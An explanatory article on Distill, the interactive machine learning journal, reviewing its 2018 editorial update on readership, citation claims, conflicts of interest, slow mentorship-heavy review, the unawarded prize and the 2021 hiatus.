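# Distill's 2018 editorial update: the journal's review of its first year

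## What was Distill, and what successes did its editors report in 2018?

Distill was a peer-reviewed online journal of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. It specialised in interactive web articles, with diagrams or code that readers can manipulate. Its first article is dated September 2016, and the journal formally launched on 20 March 2017 and ran until July 2021. Chris Olah, a research scientist, and Shan Carter, a software engineer, founded and edited it while working at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. They and the editors who joined later were volunteers with regular research jobs.

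People who work on AI safety know Distill mainly for its articles on interpretability, the study of how neural networks do what they do (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*). These include "Feature Visualization", "Activation Atlas" and the "Circuits" series. Distill also published "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", in which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that training AI to do what humans want requires studying humans.

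### Backers and purpose

Carter and Olah launched the journal with the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind and with YC Research, the research arm of the startup investor Y Combinator. Its steering committee included Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017, *Distill*), Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017, *Distill: Communicating the Science of Machine Learning*), and Michael Nielsen of YC Research.

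The money the backers announced went to a prize, legally separate from the journal, for clear explanation. Distill's prize page lists a $125,000 endowment from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy categorized its share under risks from advanced AI. It reasoned in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* that a culture of fully understanding machine learning systems could make undesirable side effects less likely.

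Distill's founders started a journal, rather than relying on blogs, because they thought interactive explanations needed a formal venue to earn academic credit. In their launch post, *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, Carter and Olah (2017) observed that the field had plenty of journals and conferences but none devoted to explanation, and that traditional venues could not publish interactive graphics. They argued that without a venue, such work did not count as a real academic contribution, and the people doing it could not draw on academic support. On the journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the editors added that researchers who wanted credit for unconventional work often had to present it in a "proxy paper", which multiplied the effort.

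According to the legitimacy theory, a journal would supply the missing credit by fitting into the existing system, and more people would then produce explanations and interactive work. The journal would have peer review and a serial number, and *Distill: An Interactive, Visual Journal for Machine Learning Research* (Nielsen, 2017) pointed out that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, which many academics use to count citations. The theory makes two claims, either of which could be false even if the other is true: that a journal can confer credit on such work, and that a lack of credit is what keeps people from producing it.

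The founders' best example was Olah's own career. In a farewell post on the blog colah.github.io (2017), Olah wrote that its articles had been read more than two million times and that university courses used some of them. Even so, the work often felt illegitimate to Olah, because explaining other people's discoveries seemed secondary in a research field. Olah responded with the idea of research debt: when researchers rush out discoveries without explaining them, the whole field becomes tiring to follow, and someone has to explain them later. Olah conceded that jobs for good explainers existed, but the routes to them were unofficial and hidden from outsiders. A journal would also be neutral, unlike a blog, which gives most of the credit to its owner and so discourages co-authors.

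That neutrality was open to question. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization, but Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, disputed this in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). Anderson found no record of Distill as a legal entity, pointed out that Google owned the web domain, and counted Google employees in 21 of 26 author credits. The editors did not answer Anderson's emails. Anderson gave no example of Google influencing an editorial decision, but the ties matter to the legitimacy theory because a journal can lend standing to unusual work only if outsiders trust its judgement.

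### The 2018 update

On 14 August 2018 the editors published *Distill Update 2018*, a review of the journal's first year or so. It opens with readership and citation figures, then describes three successes: explanations that serve as interfaces to ideas, a smoother path from reading a paper to experimenting with it, and the use of software tools to run a journal. It then discusses an overdue prize, a small community and a slow review process as difficulties, and ends with policy changes, including plans for new editors and new subjects.

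### Explanations as interfaces

The editors argued that people wrongly treat explanation as polish on top of an idea. They believed the best explanations are interfaces that give the reader a way of thinking about a concept and working with it. Their main example was *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017), an article on an optimization method called momentum.

Some background makes the example clearer. Gradient descent is a basic method for training a neural network. At each step the computer measures the slope of an error function f at the current settings w and moves a little way downhill:

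w ← w − α∇f(w)

Here α is the step size. Momentum adds a short-term memory z, in which older slopes fade by a factor β at every step:

z ← βz + ∇f(w), then w ← w − αz

Goh thought the popular picture of momentum as a heavy ball rolling down a hill was fair but too vague to explain how momentum behaves, and studied the method on a quadratic bowl, the simplest surface that shows gradient descent's difficulty. On this surface, the problem splits into independent directions (the eigenvectors of the matrix that describes the bowl), each with its own curvature λ (the corresponding eigenvalue). Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a given direction by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size. With a typical step size, the error shrinks quickly in steep directions but slowly in shallow ones. A larger step size would speed up the shallow directions, but the error in the steepest direction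 grows once αλ exceeds 2 there.

How bad this gets depends on κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With the best settings, each step of gradient descent multiplies the slowest-shrinking error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). With momentum, the factor is (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). One of Goh's diagrams uses curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so κ is 100 and the two factors are about 0.98 and 0.82. In the long run, gradient descent needs about 230 steps to cut the error a hundredfold, and momentum needs about 23. Readers can change α and β in the diagram and see how the error in each direction changes.

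According to the editors, building such a diagram also helped Goh, because turning a mental picture into a working program exposed gaps in Goh's thinking, particularly about the surprising way momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues". They seem to be referring to a result in the article's algebra. Over a wide range of settings, the error under momentum shrinks at a rate of √β per step whatever the curvature, so steep and shallow directions settle at the same pace, which the image of a rolling ball doesn't show.

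This is thin evidence for the general claim. The editors were relaying one author's experience, and they gave no measure of whether readers understood momentum better after reading the article. The interface was also partly the editors' own work. In his acknowledgements, Goh thanks Carter for completely redesigning many of the interactive widgets and Olah for feedback at every level, from the article's structure to the alignment of equations.

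### From reading to experiment

To test a paper's results, a reader ordinarily has to find the code, install it and get it to run. The editors wanted readers to be able to move easily from reading to interactive diagrams, then to notebooks in the browser, which mix text with code the reader can run and change, and finally to new experiments. Several recent Distill articles linked a diagram to a notebook that reproduced it, with nothing to install. The editors reported that a reader could sometimes run an interesting new experiment within minutes. They called this "active reproducibility", meaning that they made results convenient to reproduce as well as technically possible to reproduce.

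By August 2018 more than 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks, around 3% of those who had viewed the articles linking to them. This implies that those articles had roughly 200,000 readers. The share is small, but 6,000 is a lot of people to look at the working code behind a few research articles. The figure is good evidence that readers moved from diagrams to notebooks. Opening a notebook takes only one click, though, and the editors gave no count of readers who ran the code, changed it or got a new result from it. They had only their impression that going on to new experiments had become easy.

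### A journal run like a software project

Distill published through GitHub, a website where programmers store code, record every change to it and discuss problems. According to Distill's instructions, an author created a repository (a project folder with a full history) for the article, gave the reviewers access and emailed the editors. Reviewers and editors wrote their comments as "issues", the discussion threads that programmers use for reporting bugs. While the article was still private, a program automatically rebuilt the draft and served it at a password-protected address, so authors could share it with colleagues and know that everyone saw the latest version. On publication the repository became public and moved to Distill's account, where anyone could read the reviews and trace the article back through its drafts.

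An anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial errors in the manuscript of Goh's article, whose review exchange is public. After publication, one reader spotted an off-by-one error in an equation, and another corrected typographical and grammatical mistakes throughout the text. These checks missed an error in a footnote, which gives the flattened rate as 2√β although the formulas next to it yield √β. Even so, few journals show outsiders this much of how an article was produced, and Anderson, who was tempted to dismiss Distill as a corporate vanity journal, called the arrangement intriguing.

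The process was less open for unpublished submissions, whose reviews stayed private unless the author chose to share them. Without those reviews, outsiders could study how the editors treated accepted articles but could not compare this with how they treated rejected ones.

### Readers and citations

The editors' headline figures were more than a million unique readers and more than 2.9 million views. That averages about 240,000 views for each of the 12 papers Distill had published by then, a very large audience for technical writing. These figures provide little evidence for the legitimacy theory, though, because the founders had found a lack of credit, and Olah's blog had already drawn two million reads without being a journal.

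Citations come closer to measuring credit. The editors reported that Distill papers averaged 23 citations each in Google Scholar, and that by this metric the journal would rank in the top 2% of those in Journal Citation Reports, an annual directory of journals and their citation rates. That year's edition listed 11,655 journals, according to its publisher, Clarivate (2018), so the editors' claim would place Distill among the top 233 or so.

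The problem with the comparison is that its two sides measure different things. The standard measure in Journal Citation Reports, the impact factor, is the number of citations a journal receives in one year to anything it published in the previous two, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018, *The Journal Impact Factor*). Those citations come from Web of Science, which selects the sources it covers, whereas Google Scholar crawls the web and also picks up theses, preprints and unpublished papers. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2018), in *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, compared the databases on about 2.4 million citations and found that computer science papers had on average 3.21 times as many citations in Google Scholar as in Web of Science.

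Dividing Distill's 23 by that ratio gives about 7. Larivière and Sugimoto counted 201 journals with an impact factor above 10 in 2016, or 1.8% of the total, so the cutoff for the top 2% was somewhere near 10. Distill's original score is well above that cutoff, but the converted score is below it. The conversion is rough because the ratio comes from a broad sample of computer science, which Distill's papers may not resemble, but it is enough to put the ranking in doubt.

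The periods also differ. The 2018 edition of Journal Citation Reports used data for 2017, and a true impact factor for that year would have covered only papers from 2015 and 2016. Distill had published four papers in those years. The editors seem to have averaged all citations to date over all their papers, which gave older articles more time to gather citations than newer ones. Anderson had counted ten articles in June 2018, so two of the twelve were at most nine weeks old and had had little time to be cited.

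Distill's small size also made its average sensitive to a single highly cited paper. If the average covers 12 papers, Distill had about 276 citations in total. Suppose one paper had 150 of them. The other eleven would average about 11, half the headline figure. This split is hypothetical, because the editors published only the average, but uneven distributions are normal. Larivière and Sugimoto found that in most journals only about 30% of papers reach the journal's own impact factor. The paper with 150 citations would account for 12.5 of Distill's average of 23. The biology journal *Cell* had 869 articles and reviews in its 2016 calculation, so the same paper would have added less than 0.2 to its score.

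Even the converted figure of 7 is about three times the 2016 average impact factor of 2.2. The editors called the ranking "a somewhat unfair comparison" because it is easier to publish mostly influential papers when publishing only a few. They also disclosed that they used Google Scholar, but did not mention how much higher its citation counts are.

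## Why did Distill publish so few papers, and how did the editors respond?

In the 2018 update, Distill's editors counted 12 papers since the journal's first article in September 2016, or about one every two months. They said they had "grappled a lot" with whether to worry about this and whether to change their standards. They decided to keep them, and blamed the low output on the small number of people who could write or edit for the journal.

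### How much Distill published

In a June 2018 article in The Scholarly Kitchen, Kent Anderson counted four Distill items from 2016, five from 2017 and only one from 2018, and concluded that the journal was not gaining momentum. Distill published two more articles by August, bringing the total to 12. Anderson classed the first ten as seven papers, two commentaries and a visualization, so the editors' "papers" include essays such as "Research Debt". Distill published no more papers that year, according to ML Anthology's bibliographic listing, *Distill 2018*, which has three for the whole year.

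Distill grouped its articles into monthly issues, so the number of months with an issue gives a rougher measure of its output for later years. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists 3 such months in 2016, 4 in 2017, 3 in 2018, 6 in 2019, 10 in 2020 and 7 in 2021. A month counts if anything appeared in it, including an editorial, and a month with three articles counts the same as a month with one.

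By this measure the journal became much busier after the update. But Distill's home page lists only 16 new articles between the update and the announcement of the hiatus in July 2021, and two more after that. Sixteen articles in almost three years is slightly slower than the pace that worried the editors in 2018.

The two measures differ largely because of "threads", collections to which authors kept adding articles and comments. The home page lists each thread once. Between September 2018 and June 2021, 21 months had an issue, but the home page gained only 16 entries, so at least five of those months added none. Distill was publishing more often without starting new projects any faster.

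### A small pool of authors

The editors said Distill published few papers because it wanted a new style of scientific communication that few people yet worked in. An author had to have something worthwhile to say about machine learning, write for a broad audience, and design good diagrams. The editors thought covering a single field had made the shortage of authors worse, because it limited them to people who combined machine learning with this style of communication.

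One later author's experience fits this explanation. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) warned researchers that they would be sad if they approached a Distill article with the expectations they had of a conference paper. Greydanus, who wrote the article with Olah, imagined explaining results to a professor when writing for a conference and to a smart undergraduate when writing for Distill. Greydanus had a good result but still needed a lot of teaching from others to make the article work.

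The time involved must also have put people off. Distill's submission policy suggested that authors ask themselves whether they were willing to spend the time an outstanding article needed, often more than 100 hours.

Rejections and a shortage of editing time may also have kept the number of papers low. In the same policy, the editors warned that they had to reject many articles, including good ones that other venues might publish. They were also short of time, since helping with a single article could take them as much as 80 hours. They did not say how many submissions they had received or rejected, so it is hard to tell whether Distill lacked authors, turned too many away, or could not handle the ones it had.

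### Could a small journal change academic norms?

The editors concluded that it was fine for Distill to remain a small "bespoke" journal for the foreseeable future, provided the content was outstanding. They believed it served researchers mainly by legitimizing unusual kinds of research output and showing what was possible. They argued that both required quality rather than quantity.

The example supports this argument, within limits. A single article can show other researchers that a technique works, and anyone can then copy it. There is some evidence that people did copy Distill. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, later set up a reviewed track for blog posts. According to ICLR's *A more open process*, authors submit a post through the track's GitHub repository, and a program builds it and puts it online for the reviewers,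 much as Distill's system did. A sample post that ICLR provides has "distill example" in its name. The format evidently spread beyond the journal, although this doesn't show whether universities give such posts any more credit.

It is harder to establish legitimacy with only a dozen papers. The legitimacy theory depended on authors expecting credit before they started work. Someone deciding whether to spend 100 hours on an article has to consider the chance of getting it published, and a journal with six places a year can publish few people. Selective journals do confer prestige, and an author with a Distill paper could point to its readership and citations, but a hiring committee that rarely sees a Distill paper has little reason to work out how to value one.

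The authorship of the first 12 papers makes this problem worse. Olah, Carter or Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor in 2018, co-wrote eight of them, leaving four in two years by people who had no part in running the journal. Many of the authors also worked in Google's research groups, so their careers depended less on academic hiring than those of university researchers. Even a very successful paper from such an author is weak evidence that Distill could help someone get a university job.

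### Anderson's criticism

Anderson saw the same authorship pattern as a reason to doubt Distill's independence. Anderson attributed 21 of the 26 author credits to Google employees. Of these, 16 belonged to people at Google Brain, three to people at Google Cloud and two to people elsewhere in the company. One of the other five belonged to Michael Nielsen, an adviser to the journal, so by this count only four credits belonged to people who neither worked at Google nor advised Distill.

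Anderson also wrote that 12 of the 26 authors, nearly half, had been editors of the journal. This is misleading because the 12 are author credits shared by three people. Olah has six, Carter has five and Satyanarayan has one, for a paper that came out two months before Satyanarayan became an editor. The author lists now on Distill's home page give 28 credits for the same ten items, shared among 15 people, so the three editors make up a fifth of the authors.

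Counting by article instead of by author makes the journal look worse, because seven of the ten articles had at least one of the three editors as a co-author. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since Olah stopped writing deep learning articles for colah.github.io when the journal launched and moved that work to Distill. Still, the editors had to arrange a judgement on their own work for most of the articles.

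In a reply to a reader's comment, Anderson acknowledged that companies such as IBM had long published house journals, but noted that IBM labelled its journal as its own. Anderson suspected that Google avoided doing the same because it did not want the legal liabilities of a publisher, but offered no direct evidence. Anderson then advised Distill to separate itself from the company where its editors worked and to add an editorial board and a layer of management.

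Two months later the editors conceded part of the problem, without mentioning Anderson. They wrote that members of their small community often had social ties, and that the editors had to handle many potential conflicts of interest and often needed outsiders to resolve them. They called this typical of a young field and expected it to ease as the editorial team grew.

The editors did not discuss how many papers they had written, and their account of conflicts of interest covered personal relationships but not a shared employer. They also did not explain who legally published Distill or why Google owned its web domain. Distill's page for librarians names the publisher as the Distill Working Group, "a group of machine learning researchers" based mainly in San Francisco, but this leaves unclear whether the group was a legal entity.

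### Acting editors

Editors may judge a friend's work too generously and can't judge their own, so Distill handed such submissions to an acting editor, an independent researcher who took over a single submission. At first the editors found acting editors through members of the steering committee, and they thanked one member, Ian Goodfellow, for his patient help. Conflicts turned out to be so common that the editors wanted a way to handle them without bothering the committee each time.

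Under the new policy, Distill barred editors from taking part in the review of any paper they had written or could not judge objectively. For those papers, the editors would choose an acting editor from the relevant research community who was at arm's length from the authors. They would record the acting editor's identity in the review log and make it public if they published the article. Editors also had to disclose prior relationships with authors.

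This was a real safeguard, and a reader could check who had accepted a paper by Olah or Carter. Its weakness was that an editor's colleagues picked the person who would judge that editor's paper, whereas the steering committee had some distance from the editors. In August 2018 those colleagues were very close, as Olah, Carter and Satyanarayan had co-written "The Building Blocks of Interpretability". The policy also did not specify whether someone who worked for the same large company as an author could count as being at arm's length.

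### More editors and more subjects

The editors called growing their team one of the most important ingredients of Distill's long-term success. More editors could share the work, keep the journal going if someone left, and make it easier to find an editor without a conflict of interest. But the editors also wanted recruits who were deeply aligned with Distill's unusual values, and people already in its circle were the most likely to be.

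Satyanarayan, the first recruit the editors announced, is an example of the difficulty. The editors emphasized his background in data visualization and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, which was expertise the journal needed. But by Anderson's account, Satyanarayan had been at Google Brain since 2017. The journal's new third editor therefore had the same employer as the other two at the time, and had also recently written a paper with them.

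The team seems to have grown further. The editors had invited some earlier authors to join them, according to the essay announcing the journal's hiatus (Distill, 2021). Olah drafted that essay with Nick Cammarata, Greydanus and Janelle Tam, and both Cammarata and Greydanus had written for Distill since the update. Recruiting authors was a sensible way to find people with the right skills, but once they joined, their own articles would need an acting editor.

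The mix of authors did broaden. Olah, Carter or Satyanarayan co-wrote eight of the first 12 articles and five of the 16 that followed the update. Up to 11 articles in almost three years came from outside the editorial team, compared with four in the first two years, though some of the 11 may have had authors who were editors by then. Critics still complained about editors publishing in their own journal, as the editors acknowledged in 2021.

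The other way to enlarge the pool was to accept articles from other disciplines. The editors had started with only machine learning because they had expertise in it. They now favoured expanding slowly, as they found the right editors, and publishing all fields in one cross-disciplinary journal like *Nature* instead of founding a separate Distill for each.

The submission policy set two extra conditions for editors in a new field. First, Distill would make an exception to its usual scope and review a paper by the candidate. The existing editors would judge the exposition, and an outside editor would help them judge the science. Because this kind of review was difficult and took a lot of work, they would do it only if the paper looked very strong from the start. Second, the candidate needed another editor to share the new subject, either an existing editor or a fellow applicant, so that each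 had someone to consult about hard cases and the subject didn't depend on one person.

These conditions protected quality but made expansion unlikely, because each new field needed two willing editors, at least one of whom had already produced a paper in a style that almost nobody in the field used. A few later articles went beyond machine learning, most clearly "Communicating with Interactive Articles", which drew on research in education, journalism and visualization. Distill still described itself as a machine learning journal when it stopped taking submissions.

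### The rule on dual submission

Distill's editors were trying to enlarge the pool of authors, but they also confirmed a rule that probably kept some away. They would consider only articles substantially different from anything formally published elsewhere, and they would be cautious about work that authors had published informally.

The editors thought Distill could make unusual publications respectable only if academics saw it as a primary publication, the place where a piece of research officially appears, so it had to follow the usual norms against publishing the same work twice. They particularly wanted to avoid the impression that a Distill article was an "accompanying blog post" for a paper on arXiv, where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. If the conventional paper got the credit and the Distill article was just a companion to it, authors would again be writing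 the proxy papers that the founders had wanted to abolish.

Authors with a finished result could write a conference paper, which any university would recognise, or spend 100 hours on an article for a journal with an uncertain reputation, but they could not present substantially the same work in both. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) also refuses work already published in a peer-reviewed archival venue, but its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* explicitly allow overlap with the authors' earlier work on preprint servers such as arXiv, or at workshops that don't count as formal publication. Distill was more cautious about informal publication, although posting preprints was already common in the field.

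### The Distill Prize

Distill could use the prize to reward good explanation without asking anyone to write for the journal. On its prize page, Distill promised awards of about $10,000 every year from 2018, for work completed before 1 January, with decisions by the end of February. The $125,000 endowment was enough for 12 awards. The prize gave Distill papers no preference, but Anderson apparently assumed that it was for them and questioned how it could work when so many authors were editors.

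By August 2018 the judges were almost six months late in making an award. The editors reported 59 submissions, several of which were lecture series many hours long. They had not expected such submissions and still had no good process for evaluating them. They also admitted that they had been perfectionists about the evaluation, and said they would try to make an award by Thanksgiving (22 November).

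There were almost five times as many submissions as Distill had papers, even though the editors complained that the community was small. People could not nominate themselves, so others had thought this work worth rewarding. The field evidently had plenty of people who explained machine learning well enough to be nominated, but it seems to have lacked people who would do so in a Distill article.

Nobody appears to have won the prize. Neither the prize page nor Open Philanthropy's grant page lists a winner. Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000 and agreed to administer the prize, though when it made the grant in March 2017 it saw only a 10% chance that the prize would not go ahead without its support. The editors did not mention the prize when they announced the hiatus, and none of these pages explains what happened to the endowment. Distill's home page still advertised "$10,000 Prizes" after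 the journal closed to submissions.

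## Why was reviewing so slow, and what did the editors change?

Distill's editors were slow to judge articles as well as prize entries. In their 2018 update, they admitted that some authors had been through "a slow and indecisive review process". They blamed the amount of help they gave authors and the difficulty of helping someone with an article while also deciding whether to publish it.

### Mentorship as part of review

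When Distill launched, Nielsen wrote that Carter and Olah were committed to supporting authors with their explanations and with visual and dynamic elements. The editors knew that most researchers lacked some of the skills a Distill article needed, especially in design, and decided to provide the missing skills themselves. In 2018 they described this as a "pretty radical" way to run a review.

The editor of an ordinary journal sends a manuscript to reviewers, reads their reports and makes a decision. A Distill editor also worked with the author to improve the article, and then had to decide whether the result was good enough. This help could be extensive, as when Carter redesigned many of the interactive widgets in Goh's article on momentum.

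The editors estimated that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article. Olah had needed 50 to 200 hours to write most of the articles on colah.github.io, so an editor could spend as long on someone else's article as Olah had spent writing one of his own. The editors did this on top of their research jobs and reported that they had ended up "severely over-capacity".

Reviews were slow because the editors were overloaded. Their other complaint, about "paralyzing dual roles", helps explain why they were indecisive. They did not describe the paralysis in detail, but it could arise in the following way. An editor who has spent 40 hours on an article knows how hard the author has worked and may not want to reject it. Accepting it, though, means approving something that is partly the editor's own work. Since there is usually something left to improve, the editor can put off the decision by suggesting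 another round of changes.

Reviewing was slow because Distill required design and writing skills that most researchers didn't have, and a few volunteers were trying to supply them. The editors did not blame interactive diagrams as such. Distill didn't require them, and Greydanus noted that some strong Distill articles had no fancy diagrams or demos.

### How many hours did this take?

If each of the 12 papers published by August 2018 had taken 20 to 80 hours of mentorship, the total would have been 240 to 960 unpaid hours. This is only a rough illustration, because the editors published neither a total nor an average.

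That would be one to five hours a week for each of the two founding editors over the roughly 100 weeks since the first article. The true figure for published papers was probably lower, because Olah, Carter or Satyanarayan had co-written eight of the 12 and would have counted much of that work as writing, not mentorship. The other four papers would account for 80 to 320 hours.

That is a lot of work for volunteers, but it doesn't seem like enough to put them severely over capacity. Much of the remaining work probably went into submissions that Distill had not published. The editors wrote that they had often given tens of hours of mentorship "per submitted article", and a rejected submission could take as long as an accepted one. At the same rate of 20 to 80 hours each, every ten unpublished submissions would have added 200 to 800 hours. The editors were also writing their own articles and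 running the journal.

### The new review policy

The editors responded by taking mentorship out of the review process. Under Distill's submission policy, they would consider only complete articles and would evaluate them "as is". The review then had three stages:

1. An editor made an initial assessment of whether the article looked like a fit for Distill, which took about one to four weeks. This was meant to save both sides effort on articles that had little chance.
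2. The editor brought in outside peer reviewers, choosing them for the perspectives the article needed. This stage took about one to three months, and the reviewers gave detailed feedback to help the article meet Distill's standards.
3. After publication, readers could raise problems through GitHub issues for as long as the article was online. Distill's moderators oversaw these discussions, and could display a serious problem in the article's margin if the author did not deal with it.

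Under the new process, an author could expect a decision about five weeks to four months after submitting. The editors warned that the times varied a lot depending on how quickly authors responded. They gave no comparable figures for the old process, so the time they expected to save can't be calculated.

The change addressed both problems the editors had described. They would spend fewer hours on each article, and they would no longer have to judge work they had helped to make. Having one editor mentor and another judge each article would have solved only the second problem, because the mentor would still have needed the 20 to 80 hours. With only three editors, Distill would also have had trouble finding two for every submission.

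By default, the new policy did not apply to articles that authors had already submitted, so it would not have brought immediate relief. The editors still owed those authors the help they had promised. They also allowed themselves to adapt the process for unusual submissions it didn't cover.

Parts of this policy were older than the 2018 update. Readers had already been correcting Goh's article after publication, so the third stage mostly made an existing habit official. The first articles had gone through an informal review before Distill had any written policy.

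The editors removed mentorship in August 2018. The submission page's log of policy changes lists the removal of mentorship and the new rules for acting editors in one revision, and the 2018 update covers both subjects. The rule about judging complete articles as they stood almost certainly came in at the same time, since removing mentorship meant this in practice. The time estimates are harder to date. The editors promised to announce significant revisions, and the log lists no other change before the hiatus, but they could have adjusted an estimate without considering it significant.

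### The reviewer worksheet

Distill's reviewer worksheet described what the editors considered a good article. External reviewers used it to evaluate submissions, and the editors recommended that authors use it on their own drafts. The worksheet is undated but was probably part of the same overhaul, because the editors wrote in 2018 that they were formalizing the review process. In the worksheet, they also welcomed short articles with a narrow scope, which they said in the update they wanted more of.

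The worksheet begins with an unscored question about what type of contribution the article makes. Reviewers then give eleven scores from 1 to 5, under three headings:

| Heading | What reviewers score |
|---|---|
| Advancing the Dialogue | How significant the contributions are |
| Outstanding Communication | Structure; writing style; style of diagrams and interfaces; impact of diagrams, interfaces and other tools for thought; readability, given the difficulty of the topic |
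| Scientific Correctness & Integrity | Support for the claims; critical evaluation of limitations; ease of replicating or falsifying the results; citation of relevant work; overall intellectual honesty and scientific hygiene |

The opening question is not scored, but it matters because the accompanying note defines important research contributions to include better explanations, conceptual progress, new interfaces and social benefits, as well as new results. Without that note, a reviewer used to conference papers might have marked an explanatory article down for containing no discovery. With it, Distill put the legitimacy theory into practice, at least within its own review.

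In the communication questions, reviewers also score a diagram's style and impact separately, so they could rate a handsome diagram high on style but low on impact if it did little to help readers understand. Under scientific integrity, interactive diagrams and notebooks count towards making results easy to replicate, as do precise explanation and open-source code. Authors could include conjecture if they labelled it clearly.

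The worksheet leaves a lot to judgement. It doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4, and it has no total, weighting or pass mark. For diagram style, it refers reviewers to a Distill style guide that was still "forthcoming" when the editors froze the text at version 0.3.

Adding up the scores would give 51 out of 55 points to an article with a 1 for significance and a 5 for everything else, even though it had almost nothing to contribute. The editors can't have wanted that, since according to the worksheet even the best communicated work is only as valuable as its underlying content. They presumably used the scores as evidence and made the decision themselves.

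With the worksheet, authors could find out what Distill valued before they submitted, and outside reviewers could give the editors a view that didn't depend on anyone's history with the author. But none of its questions covers whether a flawed but promising article is worth more work, and under the old process those articles were the most likely to take up an editor's time.

### What happened to authors who needed help?

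The new policy reduced the editors' work but didn't give researchers the skills they lacked. An author who couldn't design a good diagram now had to learn how or find a collaborator who could. The submission page advised that an outstanding article typically needed at least one collaborator very enthusiastic about explaining things well. Distill already had too few authors, and offering them less help was likely to make the shortage worse.

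The editors called individual mentorship rewarding but said it "isn't scalable", and planned to spend the next year on forms of help that could reach more people. The worksheet is a modest example of such help, because the editors had to write it only once. Authors could learn from it that a diagram should change how readers think about a concept, but not how to draw one.

In practice the editors kept working closely with some authors. In January 2020 Greydanus credited them with the teaching behind the article on value learning, the part of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the future reward to expect from a situation. Greydanus restarted the draft from scratch a couple of times and found parts of the process frustrating and painful, but would recommend it.

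Reviewing also remained slow. Greydanus advised authors to allow about twice as long as for a conference paper, both for getting from the first idea to a final draft and for the review. The comparison is from memory and includes no dates, so we can't tell from it whether Distill was meeting its estimate of one to three months.

This account is limited evidence. It comes from one author, who later joined the editorial team and so was probably more sympathetic to Distill than most. Olah co-wrote the article, and a co-author's teaching is ordinary collaboration, which the new policy allowed. Greydanus also credited other editors but did not say when the article was submitted, so their help may have fallen under the old policy, which still covered articles submitted before the change.

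Distill's 2021 hiatus post supports Greydanus on the main point. The editors wrote there that they had generally reduced their help over time, but that each article still took significant work. In 2018 they had changed their written policy more than their practice.

### Short articles and early results

In 2018 the editors also hoped to publish more short articles on narrow topics over the following year, which could have taken less work to produce. They worried that Distill's expectations encouraged researchers to keep results to themselves until the work was very mature, which might be bad for the field. Publishing earlier results could also have reduced the work per article, but the editors made no policy change. They said they were considering options and asked readers for ideas.

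Distill later tried two formats that seem to fit these wishes. The first was the discussion article, in which researchers wrote short comments on a paper and its authors replied. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) appeared almost exactly a year after the update. It covered a much-debated paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a neural network give the wrong answer. According to the paper, these alterations work because networks rely on patterns that help with prediction but that people cannot perceive.

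Distill collected six comments, each on a narrow point. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh separately reimplemented one of the paper's main experiments and got the same result, although both had been sceptical at first. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that the paper's explanation did not cover. Some respondents spent weeks on new experiments, and the original authors ran more in reply.

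This review was far more thorough than most papers get, but it depended on unusual circumstances. The paper was already attracting intense interest, and Distill invited people who were working on the same results or were experts in the subject. The review also took editors' time because Olah facilitated the discussion and edited the comments.

The editors said they had wanted to try the format for several years, after a suggestion from Ferenc Huszár, who wrote about other people's papers on a personal blog. They wanted to encourage researchers to discuss each other's work by giving them an organized place to do it. They didn't present the format as a response to their wish for short articles.

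The second format, the thread, was much closer to what the editors had wished for in 2018. Its articles were short and kept to one topic, and each thread had an open chat channel for the people involved. In its 2020 introduction to the Circuits thread, Distill described threads as earlier-stage work than full Distill papers and asked readers to treat the contents as exploratory research. The researchers in that thread were trying to work out what individual neurons, and the connections between them, did in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. One article might cover only the neurons that detect curves, a very small topic for a machine learning paper.

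The editors said they introduced threads to meet the needs of this research and to fulfill Distill's mandate to experiment with publishing. They did not mention the 2018 update there or in Distill's *Thread: Differentiable Self-organizing Systems* (2020), the second of two planned trials. The earlier worry about immature results plausibly influenced them, but they did not make that connection. They also said they were unsure of the format and thought it might turn out to be great or terrible.

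Threads also changed who decided what to publish. People suggested articles in the chat channel, and the thread's existing authors chose which to include. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed. This took most of the decisions away from the editors as a group, though Olah and Carter, both editors, were also Circuits authors.

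## How did the editors' diagnosis change by 2021?

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. They planned to finish reviews already under way, let existing threads continue, and perhaps publish an occasional commentary. The journal never resumed normal work, and its home page now describes the hiatus as indefinite and refers to Distill in the past tense.

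In the hiatus post, the editors described much the same troubles as in 2018 but explained them differently. In 2018 they had too much work and too few people, and hoped that new policies and a bigger team would help. By 2021 they thought the trouble came from running Distill as a journal. They had also stopped believing the legitimacy theory, which had been their reason for founding a journal.

| Subject | 2018 update | 2021 hiatus post |
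|---|---|---|
| Mentorship | Rewarding, but took too many hours to offer to everyone | Distill's largest function, but a journal is a poor way to provide it |
| Dual role | Paralysed editors; a new review policy should help | Comes with helping authors and then judging them; hard on authors too |
| Conflicts of interest | Typical of a young field; should ease as the team grows | Remain a political risk even when an uninvolved editor decides |
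| Editor articles | No discussion | Good for readers, but look corrupt in a journal |
| Legitimacy theory | Distill mainly serves researchers by legitimizing unusual work | The editors no longer believe it |
| Team growth | One of the most important ingredients of long-term success | No longer offered as a remedy |
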